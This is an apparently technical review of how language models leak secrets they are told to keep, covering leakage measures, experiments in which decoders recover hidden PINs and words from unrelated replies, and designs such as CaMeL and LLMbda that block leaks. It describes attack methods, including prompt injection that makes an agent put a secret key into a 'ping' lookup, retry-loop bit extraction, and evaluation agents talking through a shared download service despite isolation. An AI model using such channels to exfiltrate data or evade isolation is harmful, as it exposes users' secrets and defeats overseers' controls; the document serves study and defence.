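Mutual information counts everything an observer learns about a question. For dangerous knowledge, a developer may care only whether the observer moves closer to the forbidden answer. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define leakage with this in mind. Let A be the set of forbidden answers to some question, p(a) the observer's probability for answer a before the conversation, and p(a | h) their probability after a conversation h. The expected impermissible information leakage is

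Σ over h of P(h) × Σ over a in A of p(a | h) log₂ [p(a | h) / p(a)]

Mutual information would sum the inner terms over *all* answers, but under this definition an observer who becomes certain of a permitted answer has caused no breach, however much they have learned.

The factor p(a | h) in front of the logarithm gives more weight to confident conclusions. An observer's probability for the forbidden answer grows ninefold whether it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009. The first rise counts as 2.85 bits and the second as 0.03, which seems sensible, since in the second case the observer still doesn't believe the answer.

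This weighting reverses mutual information's ranking of the two PIN assistants. If the PIN is 4821 and that is the only forbidden answer, the list raises that PIN's probability to 1/5,000 and leaks 0.0002 bits. The rare-leak assistant leaks 0.0013 bits, because a leak makes the stranger certain of the PIN.

Deception also reduces measured leakage under this definition. A reply that lowers an observer's probability for the forbidden answer from 50% to 10% contributes −0.23 bits, so a model could offset a leak in one reply by lying in another. Glukhov and colleagues consider it acceptable for the observer to become confident in a permitted answer. That may be reasonable when the observer wants to build a weapon, but the same reply might mislead a safety inspector.

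A system satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if this leakage is at most ε for every set of k prompts and every observer in a chosen collection Φ. Checking every set of k prompts is hopeless, so Glukhov and colleagues look for a bound based on single replies. If each reply leaks at most ε, they state that k replies leak at most

kε + a term for the dependence between replies

The theorem covers prompts chosen in advance. According to the paper, the extra term is zero when the true answer determines each reply, or when the replies are independent given the true answer.

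A small example shows that this is too optimistic. Suppose a question has three equally likely answers, X, Y and Z, and only X is forbidden. Two prompts get truthful replies, one about whether the answer is Y and the other about whether it is Z. Averaged over the three possible answers, each reply leaks 0.195 bits towards X. Together they leak 0.53 bits, more than twice what one reply leaks, because two replies of "no" leave only X. Ordinary mutual information obeys the addition rule here (each reply carries 0.92 bits and the pair carries 1.58). The rule fails when one counts only the forbidden answers, so a developer can't safely limit the leakage of a whole conversation by multiplying ε by the number of prompts.

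### Answering at random

To show that a system can meet the condition for a single reply, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns a safe reply such as an empty string. The safe reply must tell the observer nothing. If L is the largest leakage that any single prompt could cause for any observer in Φ, the system sets

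t = min(ε / L, 1)

Suppose the worst prompt would leak 2 bits and the developer allows 0.1. Then t is 0.05, and the system answers one question in 20. An empty reply helps nobody, so honest users also get only 5% of the usefulness they would otherwise get on every prompt that goes through this mechanism.

The mechanism reduces the *average* leakage without making any real answer safer. An assistant that would always explain how to make a toxin now explains it in one reply out of 20, much like the rare-leak assistant, and a patient user could ask 20 times. To limit total leakage over 20 prompts, the developer would need a smaller t, and honest users would get even fewer answers.

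A better mechanism might suppress only the dangerous part of each answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism meeting the condition for one reply. Measure usefulness by the mutual information between the reply and the answer to an honest user's question. For any forbidden question and any observer in Φ, usefulness is at most the sum of three quantities:

- ε, the permitted leakage
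- the entropy of the honest user's answer that would remain if the answer to the forbidden question were known
- the information the reply gives the observer towards permitted answers to the forbidden question

The second quantity is large when the two questions are mostly unrelated. A system can refuse to help with toxins and still be fully useful to someone who asks about medieval history. The quantity is zero when the forbidden answer also answers the honest question. A doctor who asks how a toxin works in order to treat a patient may need the same fact that a poisoner wants. In that case, the doctor can learn no more than ε beyond what the reply reveals about permitted answers.

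### Can anyone know the observer's prior?

All of these measures except capacity depend on what the observer believed at the start. Those beliefs are easy to specify for a PIN from a random number generator but much harder to specify for one that a person chose. Alvim and colleagues point to large studies showing that people's passwords are far from uniformly random, and a thief may also know the owner's birthday.

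A wrong or very uneven prior can hide a leak completely. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, one person in 125 has cancer, and a test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which an insurer would want to know. But "no cancer" is still the best single guess after either result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, even though the test's capacity is 0.87 bits.

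Capacity avoids the problem because it bounds leakage for every prior. It also bounds leakage about facts that seem unrelated to the secret. Alvim and colleagues prove that if a system reveals something about Y, and an observer knows of some connection between Y and another secret X, the leakage about X is still at most the system's capacity. This limits the problem that Dwork found in Dalenius's goal. For example, a single yes-or-no answer can at most double anyone's chance of guessing anything, whatever they already know.

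The limit is too loose to be useful for longer answers. Announcing a random four-digit lottery result has a capacity of 13.3 bits, which is enough to reveal an entire PIN, as the lottery attack does. Even one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 16.6 bits.

Capacity also requires the probability of each output for every possible value of the secret, and nobody can supply those probabilities when the secret is a law of chemistry. Information censorship needs only the observer's beliefs before and after the conversation. In their experiments, Glukhov and colleagues represented those beliefs with a second language model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers. A different model or a chemist would have started with different probabilities.

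The guarantee therefore depends on the collection Φ. If Φ contains only novices, the guarantee does not cover an expert who needs one missing detail. If Φ contains everyone, the condition is as unworkable as Dalenius's goal, because somebody may have connected any given harmless fact with the forbidden answer.

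## How much current language models leak about secrets they refuse to state

A commercial language model is too complex to calculate exactly how much it leaks, but researchers can measure part of the leakage. They choose secrets, put them into the model's context, and count how often an observer can guess them from the model's replies. If the observer does better than chance, the model leaks at least enough to explain that success, and a better observer might learn more.

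### Digits in lists of random numbers

Fairoze and colleagues set this up as a predicate inference game, a version of the two-secret game in which the observer answers a yes-or-no question about a randomly drawn context. In the main experiment, the observer instead guesses each digit of a secret number, choosing among ten possible values.

The observer prepares by sending secrets of their own choosing to the same public model. Since they know the right answers, they can train a decoder on the replies. Most of the decoders were small open language models that read a reply and gave a probability for each digit. The observer, who sees only text, then uses the decoder on replies from the assistant that holds the unknown secret.

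The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in April 2026. They put a random number in each model's instructions and told the model never to reveal, hint at or encode it. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then asked for ordinary things, such as a recipe or a list of 20 random four-digit numbers.

| Length of secret | Blind guessing | Best results |
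|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10% | 100% for six models, 99% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for GPT-5.4 nano |
| 2 digits | 1% | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | 0.01% | 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 digits | 10% of digits | 41% of digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

These figures are somewhat too high because, for each model and length, the researchers report whichever prompt and decoder worked best on about 100 test secrets. The two-digit decoders had also seen every test value during training, though a real observer could train on every value too, since there are only 100. Hardly any of the four-digit test values had appeared in training, so those results show that the decoder learned a general pattern.

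The 82% for Opus required adaptive prompts. After guessing the first digit, the observer asked for random numbers starting with that digit, then repeated this for each later digit. Fixed prompts reached 44% on Opus. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, adaptive prompts reached 23%, which was worse than fixed prompts.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked very little about two-digit secrets, and Fairoze and colleagues write that neither exceeded chance at four digits or more. That can't be true of every digit for Grok, because they also report that the first digit of an eight-digit secret could be recovered more than 30% of the time from every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

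Lists of numbers leaked far more than recipes or stories, but text without digits also leaked. In another test, the researchers gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots, then deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that read what remained of Opus 4.6's replies still identified the secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, a decoder using only the length of the replies was right 41% of the time. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance.

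### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues think that much of the leakage comes from suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it must protect. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

P(secret) is the protected number's share of all the numbers of that length that the model prints, and P(uniform) is the share it would have if the model picked uniformly. Suppression is 1 for the PIN assistant and 0 for the repaired version.

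Across the eight models, the rankings by suppression and by leakage had a correlation of 0.95 because one group of models both suppresses and leaks, while the other does neither. Within the leaky group the correlation falls to 0.50, but that group has only three models, too few for the figure to be meaningful. Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

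A better test put several numbers in the context and told the model to protect only one. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of six models, but never beat chance on the other numbers. Opus printed the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than its neighbours, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never printed it. The leak therefore depends on the instruction to protect a value, not just on the value's presence in the context.

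Avoiding a single number can explain some of these results but not all of them. Suppose an ideal PIN assistant avoids only its two-digit secret and gives ten lists of 20 random numbers. About 14 of the 100 candidates, including the secret, would never appear, which is already a large leak. An eight-digit secret has 100 million candidates, and 200 random numbers would rule out almost none of them. The stranger would have no better than a 10% chance of naming the first digit, but the decoder named the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets every time. Gemini must also have changed how often it printed other numbers, presumably ones that resembled the secret.

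The four-digit result for Opus needs the same explanation. If the ideal assistant held the PIN 4821, a request for 100 random numbers starting with 482 would expose the last digit, because 4821 would almost certainly be the only one missing. But the observer must first learn that the PIN starts with 4, and 100 unrestricted numbers from the ideal assistant reveal practically nothing about that, whereas real models leak much more than the ideal assistant does.

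### Does a stronger instruction help?

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful order to protect the secret could make the leak worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder for each model with their standard instruction and then changed the instruction's wording. The table shows the share of digits the decoder got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One line, "Keep it private" | Entry in a memory file |
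|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked the most under the long policy, which forbids paraphrasing, encoding or confirming the secret, even though the decoder had never seen that policy's wording. The low figures on the right may mean that a casual instruction causes no leak, or that it causes a different leak that this decoder could not read. The test also used only ten secrets, none of which the decoder had seen in training.

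Leakage grew over the course of training in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret was 2.91 bits for the version trained only to predict text. It fell to 1.37 bits after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training on example conversations caused most of the drop, and training on human preferences made no difference. If 6.64 bits means no leakage, as elsewhere in the paper, the text-prediction version was already leaking more than half of the secret. Obedience to secrecy instructions probably doesn't explain that leakage, because that version had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

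In a study of small open models, *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of wording. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN and asked for ten random even numbers. Their observer has the model's weights, so it doesn't need a decoder. It inserts each candidate PIN into the instructions, calculates how likely the model would be to write the observed lists, and picks the PIN that makes them most likely.

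The researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number one digit away from it. They recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly from about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, and 36 were among their top five guesses. The method worked less well on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo 2.

In one test, researchers gave Qwen one of four PINs or no PIN, so random guessing would identify the right case 20% of the time. Under the standard instruction, a single list of numbers from Qwen was enough to identify it 79% of the time. This fell to 60% when the researchers told the model not to let the PIN affect the numbers, and to 44% when they warned it of a leakage audit.

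One reason for the difference may be that Qwen's output is biased towards its PIN. About 2% of its lists contained the PIN, whereas a list of ten random even numbers below 10,000 would contain any particular even number only 0.2% of the time. A stern instruction can reduce that bias, but it may make a model that already avoids its secret avoid it even more.

### Stories written around a secret word

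*Can You Keep a Secret?* looked for the same effect in prose. Seven models received a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and were asked to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. No story contained the word. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

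Five of the models picked correctly between 64% and 79% of the time. When its secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a character who finds a slender stringed instrument and draws a bow across it. Models can also match each other's stories. Opus 4.6 matched 87% of DeepSeek's, more than DeepSeek itself did.

The test is easier than the two-secret game, because the observer sees one story for each secret instead of a single conversation. Opus's score of 78% on its own stories therefore implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.28 between its stories for two different words. The 420 answers behind each score come from pairing only 15 stories, so they are far from independent and the study's significance tests overstate the evidence. But the pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of words.

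Guesses about the secret word were right 42% of the time for GPT-5.4's stories and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, slightly below chance. Wrong guesses became much more common when the models were given a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. Accuracy was then 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4. One story that hides "patience" is about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast, so it looks less like a story about patience than one written with an unrelated secret does. An observer who knows that the stories avoid the secret in this way can reverse the guesses and be right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. Only DeepSeek's stories became hard to tell apart.

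Sonnet 4.6 behaved almost exactly like the PIN assistant. Under the stronger instruction, it set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when "lighthouse" was the secret, it set the story in a hospital waiting room.

The stronger instruction made the exact word harder to name. A model allowed up to 20 guesses found the word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. For GPT-5.4, however, the stronger instruction made it easier to tell which of two candidates was the secret.

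The models still leaked without the instruction to keep the word secret. When the prompt was only "Your word is" and the word, four of the five models compared scored between 97% and 100%. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction. Suppression can't be the whole explanation for leakage in stories, since the other four models leak most when they aren't told to suppress anything.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 went from 59% at 4 billion parameters to over 80% at 12 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models attend more closely to their instructions and have a wider range of ideas to write about, so a secret can affect which of several equally good ideas they use.

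Short jokes produced no leakage in this test, with scores between 46% and 55%. The models tend to tell the same stock joke whatever the secret is. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked for numbers from 1 to 10. The lists hardly varied, and their observer did no better than chance.

The joke result is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks, though. For 11 of the 15 words, Opus told a joke about atoms. For the other four, it told the same library joke it told whenever it had no secret. Neither joke relates to the words, so a reader who looks for themes learns nothing about the word. But a reader who knew the pattern could tell from the atom joke that Opus probably had a secret. The instructions in the two conditions differed in other ways, so the secret may not be the cause. Only a repeat with many jokes per word could settle whether it is.

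### Memories about a user

A personal assistant's secrets are usually facts about its owner. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests models with ten fictional people, each with about 147 facts covering their health, money, work and relationships. The model receives all of one person's facts and writes a message for a task such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, producing a declassification policy with a different rule for each recipient.

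The violation score is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, over all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that it passes on.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Once a fact leaks, it counts as leaked permanently, so the score rises with use. For GPT-5, the score was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. Stricter privacy instructions reduced violations but also made GPT-5 leave out facts that the recipient needed.

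These are open disclosures, such as telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. The scoring model counts a fact only if the message states its whole value explicitly, so it would miss everything in the previous experiments.

Fairoze and colleagues used one of these fictional people to measure how much such a judge misses. They gave Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 facts and trained a decoder to tell from the resulting message whether a particular fact had been in the context. They define advantage as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. The decoder's advantage was 0.319, while a judge that only looked for facts stated in the text had an advantage of 0.058. If each fact had an even chance of being present, the decoder would be right about 66% of the time and the judge 53%.

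The gap is partly due to the judge's low false-alarm rate of 2.4%. A decoder set to the same rate caught 14.0% of the facts that were present, compared with the judge's 8.2%. In one example, the decoder detected that the context included two books on adoption the user had read, although the email was about productivity at work and never mentioned them. The decoder could detect only that a fact was present. The overall figure also doesn't separate facts that a task needed from those it should have ignored, so it measures influence, not policy violations.

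Later work has criticised the *CIMemories* benchmark. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that many of its facts make sense only alongside others, and that the published dataset lacks a large part of its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, point out that *CIMemories* gives the model finished memories, whereas real assistants build them from conversations. They wrote 288 cases in which a sensitive fact follows only from several conversations together. With six memory systems, the assistant unnecessarily stated the whole fact in 6% to 14% of cases, compared with 23% when it could read the full conversations.

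### What the definitions make of these results

Exact noninterference fails whenever an observer can reliably guess the secret better than chance. These experiments therefore show that it fails for most of the models, under the instructions and prompts that the researchers used, but they can't show that it holds for the rest. For example, Fairoze and colleagues' decoders recovered almost no information about GPT-5.4 nano's two-digit secrets, but in the test with real users' requests, the length of its replies revealed a one-digit secret 26% of the time.

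The models also fail weaker definitions of secrecy, because the leaks are large. Naming a four-digit PIN correctly 82% of the time, when chance is 1 in 10,000, corresponds to a min-entropy leakage of about 13.0 bits out of a possible 13.3. Pure differential privacy allows that success rate only if epsilon is at least about 10.7, so Opus 4.6 could not meet any stricter guarantee in this set-up. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's two-digit secrets, the decoder's remaining uncertainty was 0.54 bits out of 6.64, so the mutual information was at least 6.1 bits. The leakage and epsilon figures are all lower bounds.

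The leaky models also do poorly in the two-secret game, and the observer needs only ordinary computing power. The queries for training a two-digit decoder cost at most $7.26 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000. The observer pays this once per model and can then use the decoder on every assistant built on that model. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker who actively manipulates an assistant can often extract a complete Social Security number.

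Their passive observer must know which model the assistant uses, be able to query it freely and know how many digits the secret has. The operator must also have singled out the value to protect. In the hardest test, the secret was one line in a memory file full of other numbers. Recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 49% to 1% (chance) for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% for Opus, but stayed at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets and other numbers present, the researchers recovered between 0.3% and 2.3% from Opus and Gemini, which is at least 30 times chance but far below 82%.

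The observer in Bhardwaj and colleagues' method needs the model's weights and the approximate wording of its instructions, and the method loses accuracy when a different model calculates the probabilities. The secrets in the number experiments were all short strings of digits. Nobody has yet shown that a decoder can reconstruct a paragraph of confidential text from unrelated replies.

The newest models in the two main leakage studies date from February and March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. *PiSAs* (2026) tests the later GPT-5.6 Sol in systems shared by several users, but it measures whether private facts appear in messages and memory stores, not whether a decoder could infer them. The results for Llama, Gemma and OLMo suggest that more capable models will leak more, although training can make them leak less. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even harmless-looking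 fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model worse at withholding memories, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Some results can no longer be checked, because xAI retired both Grok models that Fairoze and colleagues tested in May 2026, and requests for them now silently go to a different model.

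## Systems built so that the secret cannot reach the output

The models in these leakage tests had the secret in their context while they wrote. If a designer instead keeps the secret away from everything that produces the output, they can prove noninterference without analysing the network. Suppose a system computes its reply only from the prompt, some public data and fresh random numbers. Changing the secret then changes none of these inputs, so the reply keeps exactly the same distribution, regardless of the network's size or how it computes the reply. The difficulty is building a useful system that keeps the secret out of all its inputs.

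### A separate module for each repository

Tiwari and colleagues also built a system for the company in their example, where each employee is allowed to read only some of the code repositories. The company could train one model for each possible set of permissions, but with 50 repositories it would need more than a quadrillion models.

Their design needs only 50 modules. They start with a model trained on public data and freeze it. For each repository, they train an adapter (a few small layers inserted into the network) on that repository alone. When an employee sends a request, a gate picks the most relevant adapters from those the employee may use, and the system combines their outputs or weights. Rewriting a repository hidden from that employee changes only its adapter, which does not affect the employee's suggestions.

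In many networks with separate modules, the gate that chooses a module is trained on all the data, so its choices could reveal something about hidden code even if it chooses only among permitted adapters. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this with gates that compare the request only with the permitted repositories.

However, one of their gates does not strictly meet the definition, though the leak is probably small. To save time, this gate first groups similar repositories into clusters. It calculates each cluster's centre from the permitted repositories only, but it forms the clusters from all of them. Changing a hidden repository could therefore move a permitted one into a different cluster and change which adapters run.

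Tests of the design on GPT-2 and OPT, two older open models, measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text. Compared with a model trained only on public data, the modules reduced perplexity by 38% on forum posts and by 44% to 62% on code. Running the adapters in parallel added at most 1.9% to the response time. The guarantee applies only to requests sent through the gate, because someone who copied the adapters could run the forbidden ones too.

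### Retrieval limited to what the reader may open

Another approach keeps protected documents out of the weights altogether. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents and puts relevant passages into the model's context. Wutschitz and colleagues restrict the search to D_U, the documents that every member of the group U may read:

f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U)

Here x is the query, D is the whole store and g is a model trained on public data. Two stores with the same D_U give g the same inputs, so noninterference follows. Even an observer who has the weights learns nothing from them about the documents.

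Wutschitz and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 complete the abstracts of scientific articles, given the first 10%. They treated authors as users who are allowed to read their own articles. The table gives the perplexity, where lower is better.

| What GPT-3 could use | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Its public training only | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Further training on every article | 10.6 | 13.9 |
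| Passages by a random author | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Passages from the authors' other articles | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Passages from the article itself | 7.4 | 7.0 |

The fourth row is the most realistic test of a writing assistant, because in the last row the model can read the article it is summarising. The unprotected system in the second row was a weak competitor. Further training made GPT-3 worse on preprints, whereas Tiwari and colleagues found that training on forum posts consistently helped GPT-2.

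With retrieval, an operator can revoke someone's access by changing a label, without retraining the model. But each reply can draw on only a few passages, and Tiwari and colleagues argue that retrieval is less effective than training for teaching a model a style or a specialised vocabulary.

### Two models that have to agree

Under both designs, employees get no benefit from hidden documents, not even harmless knowledge such as how the company words its emails. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) let some of this knowledge through. They divide the company's access levels into two groups and train a model on each. A token then gets a high probability only if both models give it one.

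Like DOMBA, Vyas and colleagues' copyright construction combines two models by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each token. DOMBA first converts each model's probabilities to relative probabilities by dividing them by their geometric mean over all tokens. It then takes the smaller relative probability for each token and rescales these values so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the next token must be a digit. One model has read a memo containing the PIN 4821 and gives the 4 a probability of 0.91 and each other digit 0.01. A second model hasn't read the memo and gives every digit 0.1. If we take the smaller of the two probabilities for each digit and rescale them to sum to 1, the 4 gets 53%, because the first model's high probability for the 4 leaves little for the other digits. With relative probabilities, the 4 gets only 15%.

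That is still more than 10%, so DOMBA does not satisfy noninterference. A stranger who repeated the request about 500 times could usually identify the digit. Segal and colleagues instead prove a limit on exposure, the factor by which the combined model raises a token's relative probability above that of either original model. The limit is the square root of the two models' average disagreement. In this example it is 1.5, whereas the model that read the memo raises the relative probability of the 4 by a factor of 58 over the model that did not.

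Employees who are allowed to read documents at a certain level need a system trained on those documents. For these employees, Segal and colleagues train the second model on that level's documents too, so that the two models' outputs can agree on their content.

DOMBA was tested with a small model from 2018, using ten kinds of recipe and 50 films as access levels. In the attack, an observer uses the model's probabilities to distinguish a phrase specific to a forbidden level, such as an actor's name, from a decoy. Random guessing would score 0.5.

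| System | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, film reviews | Attack, recipes | Attack, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.9 | 54.2 | no access | no access |

DOMBA predicts text almost as well as the unprotected model, but it has to run two models for every reply. Like Vyas and colleagues' construction, it fails if both halves of the data contain the secret. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations can divide their documents so that no secret appears in both halves, but they have not checked this with real organisations.

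### Labels for agents

An agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, such as a calendar or an email account, to carry out a task. It often needs the secret for that task, so the designer cannot withhold it. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger may plant instructions in a document the agent reads and so get the agent to send them the secret.

Designers respond by labeling each piece of data with how secret and how trusted it is. Anything derived from that data also gets a label. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the higher secrecy and the lower trust. If Anna's assistant combines her private calendar with a stranger's email, the result is private and untrusted. Before each tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels. It might block private data from the email tool and untrusted data from the payment tool.

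Labels also have to account for a program's decisions. A program that sends the message "hello" only when Anna's bank balance is high reveals something about the balance, although the message contains no secret. Everything a program does inside a conditional branch must therefore take the label of the condition.

A language model complicates this because every token it writes can depend on everything in its context, so the only safe label for a reply combines all the labels in the context. Once Anna's assistant has read about one medical appointment, all its later replies in that conversation must be labelled private, even one that tells a colleague where the printer is.

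The usual remedy is to use more than one conversation. In the dual-LLM pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but cannot call tools. The privileged model handles those values without reading them, so no untrusted data enters its conversation.

### FIDES, CaMeL and more permissive labels

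FIDES and CaMeL both combine this separation with labels. According to Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, FIDES keeps one combined label for everything the planner has read and checks each tool call against it. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a special interpreter runs it. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it. These records allow more detailed rules than a simple scale of secrecy, but somebody has to write a correct policy for every tool.

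The two systems also differ in what their designers have proved. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one fixed kind of agent, but its secrecy guarantee does not cover leaks through decisions like the one about Anna's balance. FIDES also has an option, switched off in its own tests, to let through values that have only a few possibilities, such as "yes" or "no". CaMeL can run whatever program its planner writes, but has no comparable theorem.

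Permissive label propagation is meant to give a reply only the labels of inputs that affected it. A program might remove a document, run the model again and drop the document's label if the reply stays the same. This check can leak the secret. Suppose a colleague asks whether Anna is free on Tuesday, and the assistant says "yes" when it has no calendar. If Tuesday is empty, the reply is still "yes" without the calendar, so it loses the calendar's label and reaches the colleague. If Anna has an appointment, removing the calendar changes the reply, so the reply keeps its label and the system blocks it. The colleague can therefore tell whether Anna is free by whether a reply arrives.

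### Gaps where the tracking stops

Garby and colleagues found a similar leak in CaMeL. For example, a program starts with two public flags, A and B, both true. If the secret balance is high, the program sets A to false. If A is still true, it sets B to false. It then sends an email if B is still true.

If the balance is high, A becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the step that would change B, so B stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, B becomes false and no email goes out. CaMeL's interpreter labels B only if the program changes it, but here leaving B unchanged reveals that the balance is high. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this trick in 1974.

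The second gap is outside the interpreter, in the ordinary loop that CaMeL uses to retry failed programs, which has no labels. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so a single attempt might reveal only one bit, but a hostile program that can keep trying may extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

Label tracking's guarantees apply only to the channels it covers, and a working agent has many others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two real cases. In the first, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran the network-testing command "ping" without asking. An instruction hidden in a file could make the agent read a secret key and include it in the server name that "ping" looked up. In the second case, OpenAI had isolated its agents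 from one another during internal evaluations, with some safeguards switched off, but the agents communicated through a shared service for downloading software.

### The LLMbda theorem

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close the gaps inside the agent's own program. A program can send a prompt to a language model, run code that the model writes, and copy or clear a conversation. Every value and conversation has a label, and retries happen inside the language. A designer can build the dual-LLM pattern by having the model read untrusted data in a copied and cleared conversation. LLMbda stops Fenton's trick by halting any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a secret branch.

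Because halting can itself reveal something, Garby and colleagues prove a termination-insensitive form of probabilistic noninterference. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each visible result under two different secrets. Each may add up to less than 1, since some runs halt at a failed check or never finish. The theorem states that there is a third list ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

μ₀(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ₁(o) ≤ ω(o) for every visible result o

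Suppose an agent answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 under one PIN, and 0.4 and 0.5 under another. The larger probability for each answer is 0.5, and the two add up to 1, so the agent passes. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2 under one PIN and 0.4 and 0.6 under the other, the larger values would add up to 1.2 and the agent would fail.

The agent that passes behaves differently for the two PINs, but the unfinished runs could account for the whole difference. Garby and colleagues prove that the distance between the two lists is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.15 here. For a program that always finishes, this bound is zero, so the program satisfies noninterference exactly.

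To prove the theorem, they define an imaginary way of running each program. Whenever a calculation becomes too secret for the observer, the imaginary run skips it and returns an empty value. Three facts then suffice:

1. The imaginary run produces each visible result at least as often as the real one, since skipping a step can't stop it from finishing.
2. It gives the same results for both secrets, because it skips everything that depends on them.
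3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The imaginary run's list of probabilities is therefore the ω that the theorem requires.

Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The program that calls the language model is also written in Lean, and they proved that it follows the mathematical definition. They believe it is the first agent software with such a proof. The theorem holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker controls the model.

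The proof assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation so far, which would be false for a service that secretly retained information from other conversations. The theorem does not cover how long a run takes, and it treats all tools and data sources as part of the program. An operator who automatically restarted the agent after each failed check would recreate CaMeL's retry loop.

### Endorsing untrusted data

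Strict labels prevent an agent from acting on anything it reads in an email. LLMbda therefore includes endorsement, which Myers and colleagues also used. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject of a reply. An attacker who wrote the email can influence which category appears, but can't insert any other text.

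Endorsing changes only the trust part of a label, not the secrecy part. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay as well protected as before, whatever a program endorses and whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies, a result they call the insulated version of the theorem. The same proof works with the two parts exchanged, so a command that released secrets would leave the guarantee about trust intact. That guarantee would not limit which secrets the program released, so limiting them still requires a declassification policy.

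An agent called Randori was tested on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Randori first develops its program on made-up data until it works, so error messages from real data can't influence the code. It then runs the finished program on the real account. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
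| Randori, labels enforced | 75% | 65% |
| Randori, labels enforced, no endorsing | not tested | 54% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 38% | 38% |

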